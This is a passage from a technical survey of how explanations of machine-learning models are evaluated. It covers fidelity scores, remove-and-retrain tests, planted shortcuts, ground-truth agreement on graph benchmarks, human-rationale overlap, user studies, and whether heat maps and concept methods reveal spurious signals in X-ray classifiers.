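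One test of the scores starts with the true motif of each graph and makes it progressively worse by dropping some of its edges and adding others from elsewhere. If Fidelity+ is a good measure, it should fall steadily as the explanation gets further from the motif, giving a rank correlation of −1 between the score and that distance. The test covered two types of graph network, GCN and GIN.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary Fidelity+ | GCN, robust version | GIN, ordinary Fidelity+ | GIN, robust version |
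|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Mutag | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The robust version ranks explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions rank them in exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalises poorly on the task. If so, it may not rely on the grid at all, and a score that falls as an explanation gets closer to the grid could correctly reflect a bad model. The test can't settle this, because it uses the true motif as the standard. AUC agreed perfectly with that standard in all eight cases, which is unsurprising because both measure distance from the motif and neither involves the model. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless take the agreement as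 confirmation that AUC is a correct metric.

Their formulas also use the probability of the true label rather than of the class the model predicted. Like fitting explainers to true labels, this is misleading when the model is wrong. For example, the toy model misclassifies the scan with C = 1 and S = 0. A faithful explanation names S, and changing S to 1 corrects the prediction. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 1, so an accuracy-based Fidelity+, which measures the drop in accuracy, is −1. This is the worst possible score, even though the explanation correctly identified the source of the error.

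### Retraining the model

Images with pixels removed can be unlike those a model was trained on, so Hooker and colleagues train a new model on the altered images. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), an explainer ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the results, and measure its accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as the share grows, the better the ranking. They evaluated 18 explainers on three image collections, training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

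An experiment on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, shows the advantage of retraining. The researchers ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

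On the real images, simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals when computing the gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single gradient. But two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

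However, ROAR measures a property of the data rather than of the original model. In the toy case, the original model uses only S and is right on 90% of the training data. If we delete S everywhere and retrain, the new model has only C to learn from, and its accuracy rises to 100% if it learns to use C well. If we delete C instead, the new model uses S and stays at 90%. Since ROAR takes lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, it would wrongly rank "C" above "S" as an explanation of the original model, which uses only S.

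Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. That is plausible when both networks have the same design and train on similar data, but it assumes the two networks are alike, and the Rashomon effect gives reasons to doubt this. They also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class, as when removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

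In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training data. The removals don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak an explainer's ranking of the input parts, and the same copy can be used to score every explainer. When scoring an explanation, Zheng and colleagues never remove a larger share of the input than they removed during fine-tuning.

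One test of the scores adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, which ranks the versions from better to worse without requiring knowledge of the true cause. The table shows the results for removing important pixels first. The result is −1 if a score always ranks the less noisy explanation as better and 1 if it always ranks the noisier one as better.

| Images and explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
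|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary fidelity and ROAR both tended to rate the noisier explanations higher, and even F-Fidelity ranked some incorrectly. But when the researchers kept the important pixels and removed the others, all four scores ranked the explanations correctly on these images. On film reviews, ordinary fidelity was already almost perfect. The test assumes that the explanation was reasonably faithful before the noise was added, since noise would not make a useless explanation worse.

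F-Fidelity still scores explanations on the copy, not the original model. In the earlier example, the model computes A AND B, and both features always equal the label. Training the copy further on inputs with one feature missing would teach it to predict the label from either feature alone. "A" would then be a sufficient explanation for the copy, although the original still outputs 0 whenever B is missing.

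This objection no longer applies if developers deploy the version trained to handle missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes this for RoBERTa, a language model, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. Removing words is then a fair test of the model in use. This approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that is already fixed.

### Tests with a known answer

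A cruder test checks only whether an explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, starting from the last layer, and redrew the heat maps. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a faithful heat map should change. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same when the upper layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines in any picture without using a model. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

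If an explainer fails such a check, its output probably reflects the image or the network's design. Passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer could respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong features.

A more informative approach is to make sure in advance that the model relies on a particular feature. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added examples containing invented words that determined the label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. The shortcuts came in three types:

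- a single word that gives the label;
- a word that gives the label only if another special word is also present;
- a pair of words whose order gives the label.

The last two types imitate shortcuts that other researchers had found in real classifiers, such as "3 out of 10" in a review, where the meaning of "3" depends on the other words.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On a test set where every example contained a shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Nothing else in those examples helped predict the label, so the models trained on the mixed data must have relied on the inserted words. The check also rules out the "lazy" networks that complicate BA-2Motifs, because a model that recognised only one class's word would have had to guess on half the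 examples.

Because the correct answer was known, each explainer could be scored by how many of the inserted words it ranked at the top, and by how far down its ranking the last of them appeared. The explainers tested were gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several configurations. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for the language model BERT. Small choices, such as how to combine a word's many gradient values into one number, significantly affected the results.

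The choice of explainer also matters in ordinary use. In one real film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from LIME and from gradients times input, and a middling score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the explainer.

Planted shortcuts give the most direct evidence of faithfulness among the tests in this section, because they establish what the model uses before anyone looks at an explanation. But a natural shortcut may be harder to detect than an invented word that always gives the right label. An explainer that fails on planted shortcuts is unlikely to do better on natural ones, and one that succeeds may still miss them.

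### What a theorem rules out

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, compared with 20% for an otherwise identical person with a much lower income. An attribution that uses that person as the baseline gives income a credit of 0.4. The applicant can't tell from this credit whether earning more would improve her chance of approval, because the credit is 0.4 whether the model's output is still rising at her income or peaked just below it and has begun to fall.

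Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Fix a case x, one of its features, and a distance δ. Choose any two ways the output might behave as that feature moves by up to δ, such as rising or falling. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the chance of a correct decision when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance when it has the second, each taken for the least favourable model of that kind. Then for any rule the user might follow,

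specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the credits add up to the output for x minus the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function.
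- The feature can take values further than δ from its present one, and the baseline gives some probability to values there.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either chosen way near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP are complete and linear. Observational Shapley values are not linear in this sense, since they can credit a feature whose own function is zero. As in the loan example, the proof works by changing the model's behaviour further from x until the credit takes any chosen value, whatever the model does near x. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have identical attributions.

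A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Guesses based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random in almost every experiment. Those based on gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

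The theorem leaves several things possible. For a small enough change, the gradient answers the question perfectly. If the model is linear, all these methods do. And anyone who can run the model can simply try different values of the feature. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect changes in the output of at least ε. Testing n random values within δ never gives a false alarm, and it detects sensitivity with a probability of at least

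1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five values are enough for 92% detection. The number of model runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detection above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

The credit of 0.4 correctly describes how the model's output for this applicant differs from its output for the baseline, so the example doesn't show that SHAP values are unfaithful. But the credit doesn't support a claim about small changes near her present income. In terms of the argument by Shanklin and colleagues, users who infer this have read a claim into the attribution that isn't there. A non-zero interventional credit still implies that the model's output depends on the feature for some inputs.

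*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a theorem, checked with the proof assistant Lean, about using a single feature ranking for several equally good models. Averaging the attributions of many models gives a stable result but leaves some correlated features tied. An auditor, however, has one fixed model, whose own ranking may be clear, and the average over other models could misdescribe it.

### Averages over people

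A fidelity score is usually an average over many cases, so even a sound one can hide large differences between them. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested four explainers that imitate a black-box model with a simpler one, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. They measured how well the simpler model matched the black-box model's predictions for different protected groups, and found significant differences between groups. Methods for making machine learning more robust reduced these gaps in some settings but not others.

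An average can hide such a gap. If an explanation agrees with a lender's model for 95% of applicants in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 65% of the remaining applicants, overall agreement is 92%. An auditor who saw only the 92% might approve the explainer, although it misstates the model's decision for 35% of the smaller group. In an audit for discrimination against that group, the explainer is least reliable for the applicants whose cases matter most.

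## How is interpretability measured?

An explanation must be understandable to people as well as accurate. A printout of every parameter in a network would describe it perfectly, but nobody could use it to work out why the network refused a loan. Papers use "interpretability" and "plausibility" for three different measurements. The first compares the explanation with the features known to determine the label, and the second compares it with the features that people have marked as the reason for the label. The third measures how well people do a task using the explanation, and is the only one that requires anyone to read it.

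### Agreement with the known cause

Papers on graph networks usually report interpretation AUC, the chance that an explainer scores a random motif edge above a random edge from elsewhere in the graph. For example, if a graph has six edges and three of them form a triangle that determines the label, the AUC is the chance that a random triangle edge scores above a random one of the other three.

| Edge | In the triangle? | Score | Edges outside the triangle that it outranks |
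|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 0.9 | 3 |
| b | No | 0.8 | |
| c | Yes | 0.7 | 2 |
| d | Yes | 0.3 | 2 |
| e | No | 0.2 | |
| f | No | 0.1 | |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a triangle edge with another edge, and the triangle edge has the higher score in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of them. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half a win. The calculation uses only the scores and the position of the triangle, so the AUC doesn't measure whether the scores match the model's behaviour.

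The AUC also depends on how many other edges are in the graph. If we add 94 edges that all score 0, the triangle edges rank higher in 289 of 291 pairs and the AUC rises to 0.99. A user who looks at the top three edges still sees the same two triangle edges and one wrong one. Average precision avoids this problem. For each triangle edge, it takes all edges ranked at or above that edge and calculates the share that belong to the triangle, which gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. The average is 0.81 for both graphs.

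Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found a large gap of this kind on BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with 80 five-node houses attached to a base. The network classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer had an average AUC of 0.98, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, was only 0.51. The six edges it ranked highest contained about half of the house.

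A house has six edges, so a cut-off of six uses information that a real user wouldn't have. With the top 20 edges, GNNExplainer found 82% of the house, but at least 14 of the 20 were outside it.

### When the model uses something else

Interpretation AUC also tests faithfulness if we know that the model relies on the motif. High accuracy isn't enough to establish this. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identify several ways the comparison can fail, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises:

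- The network may be "lazy" and look for only one class's motif.
- Part of the motif may be enough for the network, so a faithful explanation can leave out the rest.
- The network may be inaccurate, or its design may force it to mix the motif with its surroundings.
- A trivial method, such as choosing the nearest nodes, may find the motif without consulting the network.

The other problems can give a faithful explainer a bad score, while the trivial method gets a good score without being faithful. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, found that simple baselines almost always beat specialised explainers on the early synthetic datasets. One such baseline was PageRank, which ranks nodes by the links between them and never runs the network.

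Faber and colleagues still use ground truth, but they built three benchmarks meant to avoid these problems. In one, a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node, so for nodes within reach of an infection, the explanation is the path between the two. None of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested whether part of a motif is enough for a correct prediction by giving a trained network various fragments of the graph around a shoulder node. The whole house led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the triangle at the top and the square below it. An explainer that returned only the triangle would get a lower score for missing edges that the network may not need.

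One proposal is to test several motifs for each type of node and use the one that best reproduces the right prediction as the ground truth. This would be fairer to explainers, but it would also change what the benchmark measures. Agreement with the ground truth would become an indirect sufficiency score, with the same weakness as other sufficiency scores on unfamiliar fragments.

A network can also ignore the motif and still be perfectly accurate. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three types of network on BA-2Motifs, and the best of each type classified every graph correctly. The house has six edges and the ring has five, in graphs that are otherwise the same size, so nodes have an average of 2.08 neighbours in every graph with a house and an average of exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. A network could therefore get every answer right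 from this average alone. For that rule, the researchers counted nodes with more than three neighbours as the true explanation, because those nodes push the average up.

The same explanations were scored against both versions of the ground truth. CAM, one of the explainers in the table, calculates how much each node contributes to the network's output.

| Network | Integrated gradients, shape | Integrated gradients, neighbour count | CAM, shape | CAM, neighbour count |
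|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN, whose message-passing weights are never trained, learned to use the neighbour count, while GIN and GC learned the shapes. The scores support this for GESN and GIN, but for GC both explainers agree better with the neighbour count. The argument is also partly circular, because it relies on the explainers to identify each network's rule. Adding one edge to the base of a ring graph would be a more direct test. This would raise the average neighbour count to that of a house graph while leaving the ring intact, so a network that relied on the average should change its answer.

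In real data, the supposed cause may also be wrong. Mutag benchmarks usually count two groups as causes of mutation, one of which is NH₂. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* that NH₂ needs activation by enzymes to reach its full effect, and that the dataset includes only tests without this activation. They consider a carbon ring with an NO₂ group the only pattern that distinguishes the classes. But only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules contain it, so a network that recognises the others must be using something else.

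Researchers can be more confident about what a model uses if they plant the features themselves, as Bastings and colleagues did with invented words. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) did something similar with Cora, a citation graph of scientific papers. They took papers that a graph neural network had put in the wrong subject class, linked each one to ten training papers from the right class, and retrained the model. One type of model, GCN, then classified 79 of 88 such papers correctly, which suggests that it was using the new links. For these papers, GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the planted neighbours, compared with 46% for simple gradients. This is good evidence about faithfulness, although the model may not have needed all ten links.

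### Agreement with human annotations

When nobody has planted a cause, researchers often ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify its label. These marked parts are called human rationales. In the film reviews that Rathee and colleagues used, the average rationale was 165 words long. The usual overlap score is F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted words that people also marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the explainer highlighted):

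F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scoring explanations by their overlap with the words a person marked can favour explanations that omit the cause of a model's mistake. Suppose a review reads "The superb cast cannot save this dull film", and a person marks "cannot", "save" and "dull" as reasons to call it negative. A model calls it positive because of the word "superb". A faithful explanation would highlight "superb" and score 0. An unfaithful one that highlighted "cannot" and "dull" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

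Scoring explanations by how well they match human rationales can penalize faithful explanations, even when only correct predictions are scored. If a model correctly classifies a review as positive because the review names a popular actor, a faithful explanation will point to the actor's name and won't match the human rationale.

Rathee and colleagues use agreement with human rationales to evaluate the model rather than the explainer. They want to know whether a model gets the right answers for the right reasons. They acknowledge that a low score could come from a problem with either the model or the explainer, and that the score alone can't show which. A high score is ambiguous too, because an explainer could highlight sensible words regardless of which words the model used. Evaluating the model this way therefore requires an explainer that other tests have already shown to be faithful.

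### Ranking the same explainers both ways

Rathee and colleagues also measured fidelity on the film reviews, after turning each review into a graph of words. The table shows some of the explainers they applied to a GCN. Precision-recall area, also used above for BA-Shapes, doesn't require a cut-off for which words count as highlighted, whereas F1 does.

| Explainer | Precision-recall area (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
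|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| CAM | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Simple gradients | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

CAM and GNNExplainer have the highest F1 scores but the worst scores on both fidelity measures. The two measures of agreement with people also conflict, since GradCAM is best on one and worst on the other. Whether one explainer is "more plausible" than another may therefore depend on where researchers set the cut-off.

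Longa and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, with twelve explainers, eight types of network and six datasets. They used AUC to measure agreement with the ground truth. They used sufficiency to measure fidelity, and combined it with comprehensiveness when the task was to classify whole graphs. For each dataset, the table lists the explainer from the highest-scoring explainer-network pair.

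| Dataset | Best agreement with the ground truth | Best fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | RG-Explainer | SubgraphX |
| Grid-House | PGExplainer | Integrated gradients on edges |
| Stars | Integrated gradients on edges | Gradients on edges |
| House-Color | Guided backpropagation | PGExplainer |
| Shapes | Grad-CAM | PGExplainer |
| Infection | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |

The two measures have different winners on five of the six datasets, or on four if explainers are ranked by their average performance across network types. But the measures sometimes agree. On Grid, the pairs that did best on one measure also did well on the other, and SubgraphX had the best average rank on both measures across the four graph-classification datasets. On Shapes, however, several pairs agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth but had fidelity scores no higher than 0.6 to 0.7.

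Longa and colleagues suggest that a gap between the measures is a sign that the network has learned something other than the supposed ground truth. This warning is useful, but the gap may have other causes. Some of their networks add up the numbers from all the nodes, so removing most of a graph shrinks the total even if the motif remains. Longa and colleagues explained only graphs and nodes that the networks had classified correctly, so the disagreements did not come from the model errors that make human rationales misleading.

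The rankings can even reverse. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both the explanation and the ground truth by the number in either. Its unfaithfulness score is 0 when the network gives the same class probabilities for the explanation alone as for the full graph, and approaches 1 as the probabilities diverge. The table shows results for edges in synthetic graphs and for nodes in molecules that the network classified by whether they contained a benzene ring.

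| Data and explainer | Agreement (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random edges | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| Synthetic, GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| Synthetic, PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Synthetic, SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| Benzene, random nodes | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Benzene, integrated gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| Benzene, SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 |

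On the synthetic edges, SubgraphX had the best agreement but was less faithful than random choice, while PGExplainer had the worst agreement and was the most faithful. On the benzene data, SubgraphX identified the ring most accurately, but its explanations preserved the output no better than random nodes did. It may have highlighted a ring that the network wasn't using, or the network may have given unusual outputs for a ring without the rest of the molecule. The two measures also favored different explainers on the other two molecular datasets that Agarwal and colleagues tested. But when they scored nodes instead of edges in the synthetic graphs, SubgraphX was best on both measures.

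In some experiments, different measures rank explainers in exactly the same order. Tan, Geng and colleagues ranked four explainers by F1 against the ground truth and by a combined score for sufficiency and necessity, and the two rankings matched on all three datasets. Their networks were about 98% accurate. They had also restricted Mutag to molecules in which the carbon ring with NO₂ determined the label, which made the network less likely to use anything else. With only four explainers, though, two rankings would match by chance on a given dataset one time in 24. Their own method, which directly optimises both parts of the combined score, came first every time.

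### What people can do with an explanation

Researchers usually test understanding by having people predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

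A false explanation can score well on forward simulation. In the toy case, a doctor who believes the model relies on the lesion C will correctly predict its output for 90% of scans like the training data, although the model relies only on the stamp S. Counterfactual simulation can expose the mistake. If the doctor is asked what the model would output for a scan with C = S = 1 after someone removed the stamp, the doctor would answer 1, but the model would output 0.

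People can also do well at forward simulation by solving the original task themselves, because an accurate model usually gives the right answer. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test with 20 texts from a beer dataset and 20 from a news dataset. Participants first classified the texts without explanations, then received one method's explanations and predicted the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so each model was wrong on only two to four texts in each set of 20. Only those texts could be used to distinguish participants who understood the model from those who knew the right answer.

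*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to study how much faithfulness matters to users. Participants saw time-series plots with a heat map and predicted whether an AI would label each plot A or B. Each of four groups saw heat maps with a different overlap (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%) with the region that distinguished the classes. Participants saw the AI's answer after each guess during training, but not during the test. Because the researchers set the overlap themselves, they could attribute a difference between groups to the explanations. However, participants might learn the rule from the feedback alone, which would make the groups' results more alike.

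A person's wrong prediction can mean that they misread the explanation or that the explanation misdescribed the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) helps to separate these causes by comparing people's answers with both the AI's output and what the explanation implies. Answers from one reasoning strategy, which the paper calls inverse feature attribution, matched the explanation in 55% to 71% of cases across four settings but matched the AI in 45% to 50%. How people use an explanation also matters. In forward simulation with an explanation available, tracing attributes and thresholds gave 74.6% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for approximate calculation.

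Decision tasks measure whether explanations help people make better choices. They need a comparison with people who see the model's prediction but no explanation. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases alone and in 88% when they see both a prediction and an explanation. If they would also reach 88% with the prediction alone, the explanation has not improved their decisions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* points out that a well-known 2018 study had no condition with predictions alone. In that study, five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerous drops in blood oxygen during surgery when they had the model's predictions and explanations than when they had neither.

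The results of decision studies can also depend on small differences in set-up. The same paper describes two studies of credit card fraud that recruited the same group of experts. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found better results with explanations than without them, while Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), using a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy.

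Explanations may help more when people can check them. In a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants used an AI's suggestion to help them find the reachable exit of a maze. Explanations that described or drew the suggested path made participants less likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong. Anyone can follow a path and see whether it runs into a wall. A doctor can't check a heat map over a scan in the same way, because seeing a tumour in the highlighted region doesn't show whether the model used it.

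## Can people use explanations to discover that a model relies on a shortcut?

Heat maps have exposed real shortcuts, such as the left and right markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. But in many of these cases, the researchers already knew about or suspected the shortcut. An auditor often receives a finished model with no hint about what might be wrong with it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer whose hospital is about to deploy a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on some of the images. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help someone in her position find out.

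### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers planted shortcuts in three image collections: hand X-rays, which the model sorts into five stages of bone age; knee X-rays, which it grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, the tag appeared only on hands from the "pre-puberty" stage.

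A planted signal is not necessarily one that the model learns to use, so they checked each model with a spurious score:

spurious score = P(the model predicts the signal's class once the signal is added, given that it predicted another class before)

If a model assigns 800 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 720 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

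They then compared explanations using three measures:

- **Known signal (K-SSD).** How closely does the shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal match a map that marks only the signal? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern (CCM).** How similar are the shortcut model's and the normal model's explanations of an image without the signal? A high score is bad, because the shortcut model's explanations then look normal.
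- **False alarm (FAM).** How similar are the two models' explanations of an image with the signal? A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the signal too. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's explanation with the map that marks only the signal.

For heat maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age.

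| Explainer | Tag, K-SSD | Tag, CCM | Tag, FAM | Tag, FAM-GT | Blur, K-SSD | Blur, CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

All four explainers highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but none clearly marked the blur. They also gave false alarms, because maps from normal models matched the tag's position nearly as well as maps from shortcut models. On the dog photographs, gradient maps from normal models matched it slightly better than those from shortcut models (0.76 compared with 0.71). Some of this highlighting could be faithful, since a normal model may respond to a tag without changing its predicted class. Guided backpropagation scored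 highest on all four tag measures and lowest on finding the blur, as one would expect of a method that mostly traces outlines.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM that these explainers don't reveal an unknown shortcut, but their results support this less directly than they suggest. By their own rule of thumb, only guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the two models on untagged images, while the other three explainers gave maps that were only weakly alike. But equally good models often have different explanations anyway, so the CCM needs a baseline, such as the similarity between two normal models trained from different seeds. In any case, the engineer has only one model and couldn't make the comparison.

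### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation methods measure how much a model depends on a concept that the user supplies. To test the tag with TCAV, the best-known of these methods, a user collects images that contain the tag and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal numbers for those images from its numbers for others. The classifier gives a direction that represents the tag, and TCAV measures how the score for "pre-puberty" changes when the internal numbers move in that direction. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues also defined six medical concepts, including the wrist and particular finger joints.

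When they tested the signal itself as a concept, the scores distinguished shortcut models from normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference (at the 5% level) for any of the signals. This is only weak evidence that no difference exists, but an auditor who never thought to test the tag would have had no reliable sign of the shortcut. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

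Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, which would spare the auditor from guessing. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The researchers estimated influence on a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, whose outputs correlated with the network's at 0.87. When they explained an image containing the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on it. On images without the signal, their statistical test found no significant difference between models that relied on it and models that did not, so they had to choose an image containing the signal to see a difference. A common way to check these rankings is to measure how many of the top-ranked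 images belong to the same class as the test image. That share was higher for shortcut models, so an auditor who relied on the check would have had more confidence in the defective model.

### Would you deploy this model?

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

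| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they used TCAV and had been told about the possible signals. Adebayo and colleagues note that this worked for visible signals. Among participants who had not been told about the signals, no method brought the median rating below the middle of the scale.

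In that group, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three methods, a statistically significant difference. Training-point ranking lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so it made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the shortcut model's rating, which seems to be a weak warning that wouldn't stop a deployment.

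A deployment rating is also an imperfect measure of whether people noticed the shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that users in its pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who gave the shortcut model a 3 may likewise have noticed the shortcut but not objected to it.

### Looking at the wrong images

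An explainer can be perfectly faithful and still fail the engineer. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a scan has either the hospital stamp S or the lesion C:

f(C, S) = S OR C

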